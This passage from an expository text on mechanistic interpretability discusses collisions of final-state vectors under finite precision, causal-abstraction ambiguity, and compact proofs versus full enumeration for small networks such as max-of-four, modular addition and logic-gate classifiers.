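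The squared distance between two texts' final vectors is a function of the model's weights. For standard smooth components, this function is *real-analytic*, which means that a power series describes it exactly near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two texts different final vectors. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of giving both texts the same final vector. The same is true after any finite number of ordinary training steps, because these steps can't map a region of positive volume into a set of volume zero.

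This proof doesn't rule out collisions on a computer. A machine can represent only finitely many weight settings, which together have volume zero. The theorem allows exceptions of volume zero, so it would still hold if every one of those settings produced a collision. Nikolaou and colleagues mention quantisation, which restricts numbers to fewer values, as a way to create collisions.

The smallest GPT-2 can take about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ different full-length texts, but a vector of 16-bit numbers at the final position has at most 10³⁶⁹⁹ states. Many texts must therefore share a state, with an average of at least 10¹¹¹⁵ texts per state. Some texts must share a state at any length of 787 tokens or more. With 32-bit numbers, the vector has about 10⁷³⁹⁸ states, which is enough for each text to have its own, but counting alone doesn't show that each one does.

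Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions by comparing about 5 billion pairs of texts in each of several models. They also took the ten texts with the closest final vectors, added every possible next token, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. They found no collisions, including in models with weights reduced to 4 or 8 bits. This is consistent with the counting argument. If full-length texts were spread evenly over the 16-bit states, two random texts would collide with a probability of about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁹, which is far too low for sampling to be likely to find a collision.

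### What finite precision does to the table

Sutter and colleagues' proof requires different inputs to produce different states only for a layer as a whole, which includes the vectors at every token position. In GPT-2, these vectors take up about 12.6 million bits even in a 16-bit format, compared with 16,000 bits for a full-length text, so there are enough possible states for every text to have its own. But the proof still fails under rounding because it stores a different code for every state in a single coordinate, and a 16-bit number has only 65,536 values.

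For a single yes-or-no variable S, a smaller table can replace the one in the proof. One number in the translated state holds S, and the others hold a code for the text. Each text then needs one extra state, which represents the same text with S reversed. A 32-bit final vector has more than enough possible states for this. If each text has a different state, and enough of the unused states give each output, an arbitrary list passes every interchange test, and φ is a finite table.

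A 16-bit final vector has too few possible states to give every full-length text its own. If two texts share a state and only one of them is on the list, no map can read S correctly for both, so almost every arbitrary list of full-length texts fails the test. These lists fail because the vector has lost information, not because they are arbitrary, and a sensible property of texts also fails if the vector has lost it. Lists of the vector's states don't have this problem, because two texts that share a state are either both included or both excluded.

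Finite precision therefore removes the theorem's guarantee that a table will always fit, and it rules out some lists of inputs. Where a table does fit, finite precision also makes it finite.

### When several features fit one causal role

Even a correct algorithm may not determine which states belong to a feature. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several alignment maps can connect the same network with the same algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that an exact causal match doesn't reveal where the network represents each variable.

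Suppose two hidden neurons both hold a + b and a third holds c. The output is half the first, plus half the second, plus the third. One map reads the sum S from the first neuron, and another reads it from the second. Both maps keep the difference between these two neurons as a separate coordinate. Swapping S changes both neurons together under either map, so both maps pass every interchange test. But for the state (3, 10, 5), which no input produces, the first map gives S = 3 and the second gives S = 10. The feature "S is greater than 5" therefore contains this state only under the second map.

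In a different experiment, we overwrite one neuron to put the network into the state (3, 10, 5), and it outputs 11.5. This output fits S = 6.5, the average of the two neurons, but not S = 3, which predicts 8, or S = 10, which predicts 15. Joshi and colleagues compare such cases to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. In their view, evidence identifies only a class of explanations that the available interventions can't distinguish.

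Sometimes no intervention on the layer is enough to tell two algorithms apart. Suppose the idle third neuron of the original adding network now holds b. The hidden state is then (a + b, c, b), and the output is still the sum of the first two entries. The network fits both the algorithm that computes a + b and then adds c, and one that computes R = b + c and then adds a. It fits the second because the state can be translated into three coordinates: R, which is the second neuron plus the third; a, which is the first minus the third; and b, which is the third.

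On the base input (1, 2, 5), the state is (3, 5, 2), with R = 7 and a = 1. On the source input (4, 6, 7), R is 13. Setting R to 13 in the base and translating back gives the state (3, 11, 2) and the output 14, as the rival algorithm predicts. The agreement holds for any three numbers in the hidden layer, whether or not an input produces them, because the third cancels out and a + R always equals the sum of the first two. Overwriting these neurons therefore can't produce evidence against either algorithm.

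We could reject the rival because no neuron computes b + c, or because it relies on an idle neuron, but these requirements go beyond the causal test. If the network only has to combine two of the inputs and then add the third, both "a + b is greater than 5" and "b + c is greater than 5" have the right causal role. On a finite machine, each has its own list of states, but the lists don't help us choose between the features.

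## What full enumeration has shown in small networks

Nobody can run GPT-2 on every possible input, but researchers have done this for some networks with only a few thousand or a few million inputs. For several of these networks, we also have an explanation of how they work that is shorter than the full table of inputs and outputs, so we can compare what we learn from each.

### The largest of four numbers

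In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and training used fewer than 2.5% of them. They aimed to prove a lower bound on each trained network's accuracy over all possible inputs.

The brute-force proof, which runs the network on every input, takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives an average accuracy of 0.9992.

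To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues first studied the networks' parameters. Each network has a single attention head, which assigns a weight to every number in the input and copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. Adding 1 to a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4, while the order of the numbers hardly matters. On the input (5, 60, 12, 57), the 60 gets about 40 times the weight of the 57, so the network outputs 60.

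The *cubic* proof relies on the output being a weighted mixture. If the network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on inputs that mix them. For example, we can prove that it is right on (5, 60, 12, 57) by checking simpler inputs such as (5, 60, 5, 57) and (12, 60, 12, 57). The number of cases then scales with 64³ instead of 64⁴, which reduces the computation to about 2²⁵ operations. The proof counts an input as wrong whenever one of its checks fails, so it certifies a lower accuracy, 0.953 on average.

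*Sub-cubic* proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. One groups all the numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst about that group. It takes about 2²¹ operations and certifies an accuracy of 0.702.

### Unexplained dimensionality

Gross and colleagues measure how much understanding a proof uses by its *unexplained dimensionality*. This is the number of values still needed to describe the network's behaviour completely if the proof's assumptions about its structure are correct. The brute-force proof uses no assumptions about structure, so the network could be any function that assigns 64 output scores to each of the 2²⁴ inputs, which leaves 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof breaks the network into five matrices, one of which holds the attention between every pair of numbers. Together, the matrices have 12,800 entries, or about 2¹⁴.

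| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |

Even the short proofs contain some enumeration, but they go through the entries of the network's parts instead of the inputs to the whole.

Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer values unexplained. Gross and colleagues also could not shorten the part of the proof about copying, and they did not have an explanation for how the weights produce the copying. These results suggest that short proofs require understanding. But both findings come from a single simple task, and the proofs gave no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

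### Why short proofs certify less

The attention matrix is nearly the product of one column and one row, and this main component is about 620 times larger than the next. Some proofs keep only the main component and bound the rest. For these proofs, the bounds were tighter in networks with a more dominant main component, so a more accurate simplification gave a better guarantee for proofs of the same length. The relationship reverses when all the strategies are pooled, because the proofs that use more understanding also discard more detail.

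The worst losses come from small errors that compound. The attention matrix is a product of several matrices, which take time to multiply out. If we simplify each factor first to save time, we have to assume the leftover errors combine in the most damaging way. Ten errors of 0.1 with random signs usually add up to about 0.3, but if we know nothing about the signs, we have to allow for 1. In these networks, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was trivial. A table avoids this problem because it records how the errors actually combined.

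Tabulating the network's output on every input also accounts for rounding, because it tests the network as it runs in floating point. The result holds only for the reduction order used in the test. A short proof's general argument is about real numbers, while the network and the proof's calculations both run in floating point. Gross and colleagues describe how to handle this difference by bounding the rounding errors in both, but they leave doing so to future work.

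But a table soon becomes impossible to build. For a network that finds the largest of twenty numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the number used to train the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and certified an average accuracy of 88.4%.

Gross and colleagues point out that checking every case can work even for some infinite sets of inputs. For example, if a program takes an endless string of 0s and 1s and always halts, it never reads more than some fixed number of digits, so finitely many cases cover every string.

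### Modular addition, from table to integral

In *modular addition*, a network receives two numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1 and has to output the remainder when their sum is divided by p, as on a clock with p hours. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task with p = 113, which gives 12,769 possible pairs. They found that it works in four steps:

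1. It represents a and b as angles wa and wb, by their sines and cosines. It does this for five different frequencies w.
2. The attention heads and a middle layer of 512 ReLU neurons combine these into the sine and cosine of w(a + b).
3. For each possible answer c, the network computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It adds up the results for the five frequencies. The waves reinforce one another at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

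The second step requires products such as cos(wa) × cos(wb), but a single ReLU neuron can't multiply two inputs. Nanda and colleagues ran the layer on all the pairs and compared its outputs with the formulas. In each of the ten relevant directions, a single sine or cosine of w(a + b) accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation. This comparison established what the layer computes, but not how its neurons carry out the multiplication.

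One hypothesis was that the layer multiplies by means of squares, using the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

For x = 0.6 and y = 0.2, this gives 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. ReLU neurons can use this method because they can approximate the squaring function with connected straight segments. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) builds a network that adds angles this way, using seven segments that stay within 1/49 of the true square.

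Trained networks used a different method. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a simpler transformer with p = 59, whose attention always gives a and b equal weight. They described each neuron's weights as a wave with a frequency and a *phase* (how far the wave is shifted). Nearly every neuron had one main frequency k, and its output phase was almost exactly twice its input phase φ. The neurons' phases were spread roughly evenly around the circle.

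Apart from a scaling factor, such a neuron adds ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) to the score for answer c. If there were a neuron for every possible phase, the total would be an integral, and the integral has a simple value:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)).

This is the cosine needed for the third step. The layer has finitely many neurons, so it approximates the area under the curve with one rectangle per neuron. With eight evenly spaced neurons, the total for the correct answer would be between about 0.60 and 0.79, depending on a + b, instead of 0.67. In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, 512 neurons share four frequencies, and the average error is only 3% to 5%.

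### What the integral added to the table

From early 2023, researchers could list everything this kind of layer does, but they had no explanation for it until the end of 2024. Yip and colleagues regard checking every input as the null interpretation, which does not explain how the layer works internally.

Their account made a faster check possible. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so a rectangle's width limits its error, and we can bound the total error by going through the neurons once instead of running the network on all 3,481 pairs. But the bounds are loose. For the four frequencies, the upper bounds on relative error range from 0.48 to 0.70, while the true errors range from 0.03 to 0.05.

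The account also implies that all of a frequency's scores shrink by the factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, so for some pairs that frequency should barely distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones. But a formula without this factor fitted the network's scores better, explaining 98% of the variation instead of 86%. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a second, weaker wave in most neurons, with twice the main frequency. It helps the correct answer in exactly the cases where the main wave is weak. The scores were already in the table, but nobody could see that they were odd without a formula that predicted something else.

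In 100 of 151 networks trained the same way, the input and output frequencies matched for every neuron. A table would be equally complete for all 151, so it wouldn't show which networks fit the explanation.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) replaced ReLU with other functions in a trained network and found that the network depends on the part of ReLU that gives the same output for x and −x. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that randomly chosen phases also work, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

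We can't always infer a network's mechanism from its answers. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examined networks trained on data with so many wrong labels that they got only 0.40% of answers right. From a table of those answers, we would conclude that the networks had learned nothing about addition. But when the researchers extracted the phases from the weights and used them to build idealised networks, the idealised networks got 95.8% right. Conversely, networks that answer every pair correctly have identical tables of answers, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms.

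Finding the short account can also depend on how we represent the numbers. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency, which suggested that they had no simple algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that only a few frequencies remain if we first replace each number by an exponent. With p = 7, for example, the powers 3⁰ to 3⁵ leave the remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 6 by 5, we add their exponents, 3 and 5, to get 8. The remainders repeat every six powers, so 3⁸ leaves the same remainder as 3², which is 2. Multiplying directly gives 30, which also leaves 2. The exponents turn multiplication into addition, which the network can do with angles as before.

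### Proofs as tests of an explanation

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used short proofs to judge competing explanations of how their networks work. Each network receives two rearrangements of five objects, each chosen from the 120 possible, and has to output the result of combining them. Running all 14,400 pairs took 2.20 seconds per network. A proof based on their own explanation took 0.75 seconds and certified an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the 100 networks. It certified nothing for most of the others, and a proof based on an earlier explanation certified nothing for any network.

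Intervention experiments had seemed to support the earlier explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that the explanation could not describe, and the results again seemed to support it. They conclude that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor bound is only weak evidence against it, because the proof may rest on needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

The failed proofs were still useful, because many of the networks involved departed from the explanation in identifiable ways, such as leaving out some terms of a sum. Brute force could not reveal this difference, since it gave an average accuracy of 100% across all the networks.

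### Networks made of truth tables

If a component is small enough, a complete table of its inputs and outputs can lead directly to a short account of it. *A Scalable, Interpretable, Verifiable & Differentiable Logic Gate Convolutional Neural Network Architecture* (Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, 2022) describes image classifiers in which every filter, a small unit that scans the input, takes at most 16 true-or-false inputs and gives a true-or-false output. After training, a program runs each filter on every combination of inputs, at most 65,536, and simplifies the resulting table into a logical formula.

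One of their examples is a filter that multiplies four inputs by 10, −1, 3 and −5 and outputs 1 if the total is positive. Ten of its sixteen rows give 1, so its enumerative definition has ten clauses. The simplified formula is

x₀, or (x₂ and not x₃).

We can see immediately from this that x₁ never matters. If the inputs are facts about a person, the rule might be "over 34, or at university and not married".

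The same filter might also produce the rule "at university, or born in the US and not born in France". Nobody is born in both countries, so some rows of the table describe people who can't exist. The table itself doesn't show which rows these are, but Benamira and colleagues let users add that knowledge, and the rule can then shrink to "at university, or born in the US".

The filter's weights are floating-point numbers, but its inputs and outputs are exact, so the table already includes the effects of any rounding inside the filter, and rounding causes no further problems. By contrast, floating-point errors can invalidate the guarantees of conventional verification programs, as Benamira and colleagues note.

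These results depend on a design that keeps the tables small. An ordinary filter that covers four positions in 32 channels has 128 inputs, so its table would have 2¹²⁸ rows. Simplifying a table also isn't guaranteed to help, because by the counting bound most tables have no short formula.

### Arithmetic by lookup

Some programs use tables for the arithmetic itself. In *Microscaling Floating Point Formats for Large Language Models*, Cococcioni, Pagani and Rossi (2025) ran GPT-2 with 8-bit floating-point numbers on ordinary processors, which have no built-in instructions for such numbers. They added an option to speed up the calculations by storing the results in tables in advance. A full multiplication table has 256 × 256 entries, which take 128 kibibytes at 16 bits each. The signs of two numbers determine the sign of their product, so the table only needs the products of non-negative values,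 which take 32 kibibytes. Since xy = yx, about half of those entries would be enough. The addition table takes 64 kibibytes and the table of reciprocals only 128 bytes.

These tables are useful because they are fast, but they are a poor way to learn what multiplication is. A full multiplication table for 16-bit numbers would take 8 gibibytes. Leaving out entries saves space, but someone has to know general rules about signs and order before deciding which ones to omit.

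Looking up each product also doesn't make GPT-2 a lookup table. A few small tables cover the individual operations, but the model's behaviour depends on how billions of lookups are combined, and a table of that behaviour would still be far too long to write down.

### Beyond toy tasks

In the number and permutation tasks, a simple rule gives the correct answer, so researchers could grade every row of the table. Gross and colleagues' method works for any aspect of performance that has a formal specification. *French* has no such specification, so even with a complete table of GPT-2's states, researchers could not certify that a proposed feature picks out French texts.

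Short proofs have also been hard to extend to language models, partly because people have had to write a new one for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how to construct such proofs in principle from a *crosscoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one set of features. On a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the researchers obtained meaningful bounds within single layers of neurons, but the bound for the whole model was vacuous because the errors were too large.

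Another approach covers only some inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verification programs to find parts of image classifiers that provably agree with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. Such a region contains infinitely many points in the idealised network, so the programs prove agreement without checking each one.
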